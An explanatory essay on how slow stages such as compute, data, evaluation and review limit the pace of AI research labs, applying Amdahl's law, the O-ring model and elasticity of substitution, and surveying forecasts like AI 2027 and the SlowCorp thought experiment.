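# How slow stages limit the speed of AI research labs: data, compute, evaluation and review

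## How one slow stage limits a whole process

An AI research lab improves its models by repeating a cycle. Somebody proposes a change to how the lab trains a model, engineers prepare the data and code for a test, a cluster of specialised chips runs the test, and people review the results and decide whether to include the change in the next model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of these cycles at once. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, which raises the question of how much faster the models will improve.

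How much AI speeds up a lab depends both on how good it is at the stages it takes over and on how long the other stages take. If AI speeds up coding but not data preparation or review, those slower stages take up most of the remaining time. A lab's bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the stage or input whose expansion would raise the lab's output most at a given moment. Output here means how much the lab's models improve per month or year of calendar time. Researcher uplift, by contrast, is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. An engineer who produces five times as much code with AI has an uplift of five by one measure, but the lab's models may improve no faster if nobody has the time or the chips to test that code.

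### From an idea to an improved model

There is no agreed list of the stages. The most detailed attempt is _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It divides the work of a leading lab into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, though they call the ratings quite subjective. The list is useful mainly because it counts two halves of a task separately wherever AI might plausibly take them over at very different times.

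A less detailed list is enough to show how stages limit one another. The last column below gives a made-up number of days for each stage, for the arithmetic that follows.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing a question and an experiment that could answer it | Researchers, with AI models suggesting and criticising ideas | 1 |
| Data | Collecting, filtering or generating training examples; building training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring on which a model practises) | Data engineers, outside contractors, AI models that write examples | 2 |
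| Coding | Writing and debugging the code for training and testing | AI coding agents and the engineers who direct them | 3 |
| Queue and run | Waiting for chips, then running the job on them | Scheduling software, the cluster, infrastructure engineers | 2 |
| Evaluation | Measuring what changed and whether the effect is real | Automatic tests, human graders, researchers | 1 |
| Review | Deciding whether the code or method goes into use | Senior researchers, code reviewers, safety staff | 1 |

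The "run" stage involves more human work than its name suggests. Epoch AI includes in it monitoring running jobs and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters healthy and busy, and keeping the service to customers stable. Serving customers and doing long final training runs also take up chips that research could use. The lab's experiment compute is what remains for testing ideas.

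Real projects are less orderly than the table, since some stages overlap and a disappointing evaluation sends people back to the data. But the stages do differ in how easily AI can take them over, as researchers expected in 2024. Everyone interviewed that year for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, and much less on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

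Writers on this subject use three models of what happens when some stages speed up and others do not, often without distinguishing them. Amdahl's law is about elapsed time, Michael Kremer's O-ring model is about quality, and the elasticity of substitution is about quantities. Applying them to the same lab produces different numbers and sometimes leads to different recommendations.

### Elapsed time: Amdahl's law

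In the 1960s some engineers thought the way to build faster computers was to have many processors work on one problem at the same time. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that the work processors could not share would limit the gain. Around 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential, and that fraction had hardly changed in ten years. A machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping, though Amdahl thought it highly improbable that it could be cut to a third. Even then, the housekeeping would limit the whole machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors handled the rest.

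The paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name is simple algebra: if a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $S$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/S}$$

times faster. In the invented cycle, design and coding take four of the ten days. Suppose AI makes both of them ten times faster. They shrink to 0.4 days, the other stages still take six, and the cycle falls from 10 days to 6.4, a speed-up of 1.56. Making design and coding a hundred times faster gets the lab to 1.66. If they took no time whatever, the speed-up would be 10/6, or 1.67, and that is the ceiling.

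Now suppose the lab also halves the time for data, evaluation and review. These are smaller improvements than the tenfold gain in coding, but they save two more days. The cycle drops to 4.4 days and the speed-up rises to 2.27 times. Queueing and running, which took a fifth of the original cycle, take 45% of the new one.

A slow stage limits the speed-up even more when stages overlap. If one team prepares the data while another writes the code, the original cycle takes eight days, because the two days of data work happen during the three days of coding. If AI then makes design and coding ten times faster, the data work takes longer than the coding, and the cycle falls only to 6.1 days, a speed-up of 1.31. AI saves as many working hours as it does without overlap, but fewer of them shorten the cycle, because the project still has to wait for the data.

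Such ceilings are only as reliable as the estimate of the fraction $f$, which people tend to treat as fixed. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* objects that the published estimates of how much knowledge work has to stay human come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none of them measures the minimum the work requires. A review that takes a day might need a day, or it might take that long because nobody has had a reason to shorten it. This objection seems right, but it casts doubt on precise values for the ceiling more than on whether a ceiling exists.

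Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents, where the human share of the work is specifying what they want, checking the results and correcting them. The paper notes the standard counterpoint from parallel computing, Gustafson's law: with more processors, people tend to take on bigger problems in the same time rather than just finish the old ones sooner. A lab where code takes little effort to write may well do the same and run ten variants of an experiment where it used to run one. If it has the chips for ten variants and somebody to read the results, it would learn more per cycle, but the cycle would not get any shorter.

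The slowest stage limits a lab's throughput, which is the number of candidate changes it gets through in a week, as opposed to the time each one takes. Suppose the cluster can run 20 candidate changes a week and the reviewers can check 12. The lab gets 12 reviewed changes a week, even if AI multiplies the number of ideas by two or by fifty. Faster coding takes 2.7 days off each cycle but doesn't raise that number. Hiring enough reviewers to check 24 a week raises it only to 20, because the cluster then becomes the limit and more reviewers don't help.

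Elapsed time and throughput are different measures, but low throughput at one stage soon adds to elapsed time. If the cluster keeps running 20 candidates a week and reviewers finish only 12, the backlog grows by eight a week. After ten weeks 80 candidates are waiting, and a new one waits nearly seven weeks for a review that the table lists as taking one day. Elapsed time matters more when each experiment builds on the result of the last, while throughput matters more when a lab is trying hundreds of unrelated tweaks.

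### Quality: Kremer's O-ring model

Neither measure has anything to do with whether the work is any good. For that, economists turn to Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. Kremer considers a product that passes through $n$ tasks and gives each worker a quality $q$, the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's performance of the task. A $q$ of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely, or a certainty of spoiling it slightly. Leaving capital aside, the expected value of the product is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

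$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

Five stages at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59. Perfecting one of them raises the product to 0.66, while raising all five to 0.95 brings it to 0.77. The product shrinks sharply over long chains, which matters for AI agents that work through many steps by themselves. According to Liang, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and only 0.6% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time.

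In Kremer's model, quantity cannot replace quality within one chain of production, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. A thousand sloppy experiments might also fail to replace a careful one, but this is less clear because a lab can repeat an experiment and average the results.

In Kremer's O-ring model, the qualities of the stages multiply, so five stages at 0.9 give 0.59, which is considerably worse than the weakest stage. People often summarise the model by saying that a process is only as good as its weakest link, but that describes a different model, in which output equals the minimum of the stages, here 0.9. Marginal Revolution's *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* uses this summary when it says that the model predicts productivity akin to 120 if AIs at an IQ of 160 work with humans at 120. If output equals the minimum, improving any stage except the worst is a waste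 of money. If qualities multiply, a 5% improvement in any stage raises output by 5%, and the absolute gain is largest when the other stages are already good.

Dutt's *How to AI?* gives an example in which improving one task makes the overall result worse. Two tasks each have a quality of 0.5, and overall quality is their product, 0.25. AI raises the first task's quality to 0.9 but makes the second task harder, so its quality drops to 0.2. The product falls to 0.18, a loss of 28%, whereas adding the two qualities would have shown a small gain. The same could happen in a lab if AI writes the code and the review gets worse because the reviewer no longer knows how the code works.

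Multiplying the stages' quality scores assumes that mistakes at different stages are independent, which fits a lab rather poorly. Evaluation and review exist to catch earlier mistakes. A reviewer who catches half the faults in code of quality 0.9 in effect raises its quality to 0.95. But if the same AI model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same mistakes it made when writing, in which case review adds less protection than one would expect from its score.

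Kremer also models a version where tasks are done in sequence and workers can discard a defective item before anyone does more work on it. Late mistakes then do the most damage, because they destroy the work of every earlier stage. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. This is a reason for AI labs to run small tests early. A bug found in a ten-minute trial wastes ten minutes, rather than the month of cluster time it would waste if found at the end of a month-long training run.

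### Quantities: the elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's cycle needs every stage in a fixed proportion. Real labs have some room for exchange: a shortage of chips is less painful if researchers think harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The usual formula, which economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, is

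$$Y=\left(\sum_i a_i\,x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $x_i$ is how much of stage $i$ gets done compared with the starting point, and the weights $a_i$, which add up to one, give each stage's importance.

Charles Jones points out in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011) that this is a kind of average, and that different values of $\sigma$ give different means. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, output becomes the minimum of the inputs, so the scarcest input alone determines it. At 0.5 output is the harmonic mean, and at 1 it is the geometric mean. When $\sigma$ is very large, output is the arithmetic mean, and plenty of one input fully makes up for a lack of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a scarce one limits output however abundant the others become. When it is above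 1, they are substitutes, and no single input can limit output indefinitely.

When $\sigma=0.5$, the exponent inside the bracket is −1. If the stages with weight $f$ become $S$ times more productive and the others do not change, the formula reduces to $1/((1-f)+f/S)$, which is Amdahl's law again. Some people therefore describe Amdahl's law as the case $\sigma=0.5$, while others describe it as the case of perfect complements, $\sigma=0$. Both are correct, under different assumptions about whether resources can move between stages.

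*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses how much a person gains from finishing one task faster when they can shift time freely between tasks. If the tasks are perfect complements, the person spends the saved hours on the other tasks, and Amdahl's formula gives the gain, which is the lower bound. The upper bound is the full speed-up on the accelerated task, which applies when the tasks are perfect substitutes and the person drops everything else. If each stage instead keeps its own staff and machines, speeding up one stage helps much less, and when $\sigma$ is near zero it doesn't help at all.

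These assumptions give very different results for the invented lab, where design and coding have a weight of 0.4 and AI makes them ten times more productive.

| Elasticity σ | Gain, each stage keeps its own resources | Ceiling if design and coding become free | Gain, time moves freely between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00x | 1.00x | 1.56x |
| 0.3 | 1.24x | 1.24x | 1.74x |
| 0.5 | 1.56x | 1.67x | 1.89x |
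| 1 | 2.51x | none | 2.51x |
| 2 | 3.48x | none | 4.60x |

The ceilings in the middle column assume that each stage keeps its own resources. A lab falls somewhere between the two outer columns, because only some resources can move between stages. Engineers with less code to write can move to data work or review, but chips can't replace reviewers, and a contractor who grades chemistry answers can't run a cluster.

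The middle column is an instance of a result in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They ask what happens to an economy when machines perform some tasks infinitely well at no cost. With $\sigma$ below 1, the exponent in the formula is negative, so as those tasks become infinitely abundant their term shrinks to zero and drops out. What remains is the share of the tasks that nobody has improved. If the free tasks had a cost share $s$, output rises by a factor of

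$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ this equals $1/(1-s)$, the form in which people usually quote the result. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country roughly 2% richer. The gain would be smaller at $\sigma=0.3$, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. At that value, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth.

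These numbers are surprisingly small, and they depend on assumptions that a lab may not meet. The calculation measures a task's importance by its share of costs, which is reasonable when firms buy inputs in competitive markets, but a lab does not buy its own stages in a market. Computing might take two days in ten and well over half of the money, so the formula would give quite different answers for its share of time and its share of cost. The calculation also leaves the other tasks unchanged, with nobody moving over to help with them. Finally, it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti defend this by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks, as when the tractor replaced the ox for tilling, and they warn that new tasks could even lower output if each one is another link that can fail. This is a fair way to model farming, but it is less clearly right for research, where a good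 idea sometimes makes a whole stage unnecessary.

The result depends mostly on the value of $\sigma$, as the table shows. Decent evidence suggests that $\sigma$ is below 1 for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, with estimates mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and treat these as an upper bound for substitution between tasks. They add that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced everything else, people would have spent a growing share on it. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones makes the same point by noting that nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the early 1970s, although a desk today holds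 roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of that time.

None of this settles the value of $\sigma$ inside an AI lab, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from data on four companies. Modellers of research also disagree about it. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, use a form equivalent to $\sigma=1$ for the tasks of a research project, which removes the ceiling by assumption. Jones leans the other way in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. Much of the disagreement is about whether a person will still have to make those decisions in a few years.

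### Lifting the limit

A lab that has found its slow stage can put more resources into it, work around it, or automate it along with the rest.

Adding resources to a slow stage speeds up the whole process until another stage becomes the constraint. Dutt describes the work for firms in general as finding the constraint, fixing it and looking for the next one. A lab can move engineers into review within a week, but new data centres take years. Amdahl gave a reason in 1967 to expect the remaining bottlenecks to be stubborn, which is that somebody would already have overcome them if they were easy. He added that engineers had still overcome one obstacle after another.

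A lab can work around a slow stage by sending less through it. If reviewers can check only 12 of 20 candidate changes a week, a quick automatic test can discard the worst eight first. The lab then gets 12 better changes from the same reviewers, to the extent that the test separates good from bad. Small trial runs can also replace large ones. Liang observes that where a machine can check the answer, as with code that has tests or mathematics with formal proofs, the human effort needed for checking no longer has to grow with output. Some steps may exist only because humans do the work. Epoch AI's example is the memo that summarises an experiment's key takeaways, which AI researchers with other ways of sharing results might never need to write.

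Automating the slow stage too has the largest potential of the remedies, but its timing is the least certain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and had only kept improving the machines on tasks already automated by then, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks were automated when, and the underlying gap between machine and human progress nearly vanishes if the true rate of automation was half as high. In their model, performing 95% of tasks for free multiplies output by only about 3.6 at $\sigma=0.3$, but growth explodes when the last 5% is automated too.

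How much automation speeds up the whole process therefore depends heavily on how soon the last stages are automated after the first. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, because automation may come sooner than Jones allows. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. These claims are about whole economies. A lab might automate all its stages sooner, because it has far fewer stages than an economy has tasks and nearly all of them are done on a computer.

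Automating a check can increase the number of changes that pass but lower their quality. Suppose human reviewers pass 12 changes a week, of which 90% are sound, and an automatic reviewer passes 20, of which 80% are sound. If the changes are separate tools that people can drop when they fail, the automatic reviewer is better, because it yields 16 sound changes a week instead of about 11. If a week's changes all go into a single training run that any bad change would spoil, the chance of a clean run falls from 28% with human reviewers to about 1% with the automatic one.

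## Thought experiments about a lab with far more researchers

If AI could do everything a lab's researchers do, the lab could have as many researchers as its chips could run. Several writers have used this extreme case to ask which stages would still hold a lab back once labour was no longer scarce. Nobody has run such a lab, so they rely on researchers' guesses, analogies and economic models. Their estimates range from about two to two thousand times the usual pace of progress.

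### Five researchers with 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, had replaced each person at their company. The copies have the same skills as the people they replace and can do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet, so the company has 900 times as much intellectual labour as before. Its compute for experiments and training grows only at the usual rate. The copies run on separate chips, which is a generous assumption because a real lab would have to choose between running AI researchers and running experiments.

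Each interviewee estimated how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone, and then how long the company would need to make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years. Forethought summarises the estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, and says the researchers were very unsure of them. The table gives the individual answers as multiples, along with the interviewees' guesses about four ways of getting more out of the same chips.

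| Researcher | One past project | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x over 3 years, 2–2.5x over 10, 3x over 30 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 2–10x | 3.3x over 5 years | 1.5–2x | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
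| 3 | 8–11x, perhaps far more | 20x over 60 years | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x over 3 years, 2.5–3.3x over 10 | 2–5x | 2–5x | Very large | Little |
| 5 | No figure | 3x over 3 years, 5–10x over 10 | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x | 1.05x |

Amdahl's law shows how far apart these answers are. If the copies do their share of the work 30 times faster, an overall speed-up of 2 means that 48% of the original time went to work they don't speed up. For an overall speed-up of 20, that share must be less than 2%.

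Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that jobs were already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not speed up research enormously. The constraint would matter less for small experiments, where writing the code tends to take more effort than running it. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

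They also expected trouble outside the cluster, because robotics needs data from the physical world, which would arrive far more slowly than the copies could think. The copies might also be hard to organise, and could create work for one another by having to review each other's code.

The largest disagreements were about how much the copies could save. One researcher counted any experiment that answers a misguided question as a bug, and thought avoiding such experiments would help a great deal. Another thought competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as the noise in the results allows. On allocation, one view was that labs already keep their chips very busy, while another was that companies waste a lot of effort on poor communication and projects of doubtful value.

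The overall estimates do not follow from the individual savings. Researcher 5's four savings multiply to about 1.5 at most, but they expected progress to be 3 to 10 times faster. Researcher 3's savings multiply to at least 400, but their overall estimate was 20. An exact match is not expected, because the savings overlap and most apply only to the experimental part of a project, but the overall figures still look more like impressions than calculations.

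Five people is a tiny sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also makes the copies as good as people at everything, whereas real AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It therefore leaves out delays at the human stages where AI is weaker, and mainly tests how much researchers think compute would matter without those delays.

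Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered less extreme automation, drawing on interviews with eight researchers about their actual jobs. All of them expected coding and debugging to be automated first. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write and run experiments from a plain description, which could cover half or more of their work, based on how they said they spent their time. Two others expected modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists have turned out to be closer on coding. But Owen warned that saving hours on tasks might not speed up projects, because compute is limited and doing more of today's important tasks may bring diminishing returns.

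### *AI 2027* and the least automated activity

Much larger numbers come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its companion *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with no AI help and no increase in compute. It then divides that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with the AI available at that point. The table shows the median estimates. The last column is the human-only time divided by the multiplier, as if the multiplier stayed the same until the next milestone.

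| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time to the next milestone | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that the lab's best engineer does, much faster and cheaper | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |
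| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | – | 2,000 | – |

Research that would take humans more than a century is thus done in less than two years. The forecasters were very unsure of the inputs. Their 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step.

Steve Newman (2025) argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the multipliers are too high, because research includes many activities besides experiments and some will be harder to automate than others. Medicine and law, for example, may each need their own data and their own experts to judge the output. If a thousandth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most a thousand times faster, so a speed-up of 2,000 would be impossible.

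The forecasters had anticipated this objection. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not shorten it, AI can still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments, because the lab learns more from each one. This is correct, and Amdahl's law does not rule it out, because the law is only about time. Newman answers that progress is not simply the product of two factors, and that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

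Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not write *AI 2027*, gave a stronger reply in the comments. He argued that the milestones already require AI to match people at every research task, including any that would otherwise be the bottleneck. An AI that cannot judge evaluations as well as the best researchers is therefore not yet a superhuman AI researcher, however well it does everything else.

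Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI helps with 190 of them but not the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work and cap the speed-up at 100 times. Greenblatt replied that an AI researcher that runs 30 times faster than a human would speed up those ten by 30 times even if it were only as good at them as a human, which would raise the cap to 3,000 times.

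Greenblatt also compared AI research with pure mathematics. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians worked at a thousand times human speed, mathematics would presumably advance more than a thousand times faster, even though, like AI research, it consists of many different activities. AI research differs because it needs chips. Anyone who expects a fully automated lab to stay slow therefore has to argue that compute, or something else besides the researchers' thinking, will limit it, and that the lab can't work around that limit.

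Newman accepted much of this. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law will limit progress once a lab has reached each milestone, but adds that milestones defined so broadly may take longer to reach. Newman still wonders how fast AI will improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speed-ups are possible while the supply of compute, real-world data and human experts stays roughly fixed.

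Greenblatt's reply seems right, but partly because of how the milestone is defined. A lab whose AI excels at 190 activities out of 200 has not reached the milestone, and until it does, the remaining ten slow it down as Newman said. Newman's objection is therefore a better argument about when the milestones arrive than about what follows them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, expects this period of uneven ability to be fairly short, because coding projects that take people months are also full of vague subtasks, and an AI that can handle those will probably handle other vague work. Newman took this to mean that even a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general intelligence, which makes the first milestone harder to reach.

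Greenblatt guessed that much better judgement and flawless code could make a fixed number of chips more than 100 times as useful. Greenblatt reasoned that the best employee of an AI company probably uses compute 10 times as well as the median one, so an AI that exceeded the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would use it 100 times as well as that employee. This extends a trend among humans far beyond the human range, and the tenfold gap is itself a guess. Greenblatt thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high, but also that some of its human-only times were too long.

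### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

A lab with researchers 50 times faster than today's is hard to imagine, so *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) starts from a lab whose researchers are much slower. It compares three invented companies that have the same total compute but differ in how many staff they have, how good those staff are and how much time they have to work.

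| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | Like a leading lab after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

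NormalCorp represents a leading lab in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same lab after full automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. A factor of three in that speed comes from working around the clock. What they do in one calendar year would take people 50 years, so the table lists AutomatedCorp as having 50 years and one-fiftieth of its chips.

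The argument then goes as follows.

1. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. It should therefore achieve much less with the same computing. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Time again increases by a factor of 50, the staff grows and its quality rises.
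3. Unless something makes today's labs a special case, the second step should bring a similar gain, so AutomatedCorp should be at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20.

The staff grows by a factor of 5 in the first step and 50 in the second because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way, and this gets worse in larger groups. A common model treats $n$ times as many workers as $n^p$ times as much labour, with $p$ below 1. Greenblatt and Lifland in effect set $p$ to 0.7 for the smaller company and 0.3 for the larger, and $5^{0.7}$ and $50^{0.3}$ are both a little over 3. AutomatedCorp's extra 196,000 workers therefore only about triple its effective labour, and most of its advantage comes from speed.

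The guess of 20 is about algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly the lab finds ways to get more from its chips. Models also improve because labs train them on more chips, and AutomatedCorp does not get any more, so its overall progress would speed up by a smaller factor. Greenblatt and Lifland think that if the algorithmic multiplier exceeds 20, the lab would probably make at least three years of overall progress within a year.

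Anyone who thinks that slow researchers would cripple a lab but fast ones would hardly help has to explain the difference, and a low elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is one explanation. In the CES formula from the previous section, with equal weights and $\sigma=0.5$, cutting labour by a factor of 50 cuts output by a factor of 25.5, while increasing labour by a factor of 50 does not quite double output. At $\sigma=1$, the same changes in labour cut or raise output by a factor of about 7. The argument from slow corporations therefore depends on labour and compute not being strong complements at the amounts labs have today.

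Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this problem and compare it to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times the usual amount does little good. They doubt that it matters much for AI. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and adding more has kept helping. If labour and compute worked well together only in a narrow range of proportions, labs should have left that range long ago.

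A critic in the comments on *Slow corporations* replied that this history uses the wrong measure, because progress might be limited by the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. The largest runs have grown along with research compute, so this number may have hardly changed since 2012. If so, the past is a poor guide to what happens when labour grows faster than this number. The critic doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments at the scale of GPT-2, because nobody could have told from models that small whether the idea worked.

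Greenblatt replied that results from experiments that are smaller, but still large in absolute terms, probably carry over to larger models to some extent, since labs still use old inventions such as the transformer. Greenblatt added that a fully automated lab could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. This would mean giving up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which Greenblatt equates to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The critic agreed that this could be a sensible strategy. The objection still weakens the evidence from history. Experiments could settle the disagreement about how well small experiments predict large ones.

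Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for every researcher and no methods suited to that ratio. Current labs developed their methods gradually as compute grew. If SlowCorp had always had so few researchers, it would have automated its parameter searches and learned to finish large training runs in a day. It would then do much better, though the commenter found it very hard to say how much. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because the whole argument depends on a confident intuition about SlowCorp.

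### How many researchers can work at once

With an exponent of 0.3, each extra researcher adds less than the last but always adds something, so a lab with enough copies could in principle work at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. However many engineers join the team at a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, make it and test it, probably several times over.

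Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that effective research equals the labour and equipment available to a lab or the amount it can usefully absorb, whichever is smaller. The amount it can absorb depends on its current methods of dividing, coordinating and combining work, which Trammell calls parallelisation technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example.

In AI research, part of this ceiling comes from experiments, because the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A run that takes a month would feel like four years to a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person. The rest comes from coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they try different things and learn from one another's results. Automation could raise the ceiling a lot at once, since AI copies can start with identical knowledge and share their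 logs instantly. But copies of one model also share its biases, which could slow them down. For example, a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not estimate which case is most likely. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

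A ceiling on the number of workers would not hurt AutomatedCorp much, because its extra workers only triple its effective labour. Waiting for experiments is a more serious problem. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the fact that a company with 50 years could run training jobs that last for years, but this fact may still affect readers' intuitions.

### A lab where some tasks always stay human

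The scenarios above eventually give AI every research task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a lab in which people always keep some of them, though a shrinking share. The lab has a fixed number of human researchers, $L$, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, and people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. The tasks are complements, so $\sigma$ is below 1. If the lab could run unlimited AI researchers, its research capacity would be

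$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

When $\sigma$ is near zero, this is Amdahl's ceiling, so automating half of the tasks at most doubles research capacity, and automating 90% multiplies it by at most 10. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the maximum multiples are about 6 and 370. Human tasks still limit the lab, but the limit rises steeply as their share of the tasks falls.

Progress can therefore accelerate without new chips or staff, even though automation is never complete. For this to happen, AI has to take over more of the remaining human tasks and need less compute to run, fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If AI takes over more tasks but still needs as much compute, the lab only spreads the same amount of AI labour more thinly.

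Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate both rates, each measured in doublings per doubling of the lab's cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if both exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for the ceiling that human tasks impose and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations reflect only the spread of the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so in this model the cost of running AI is more likely to be the bottleneck than the tasks that stay human.

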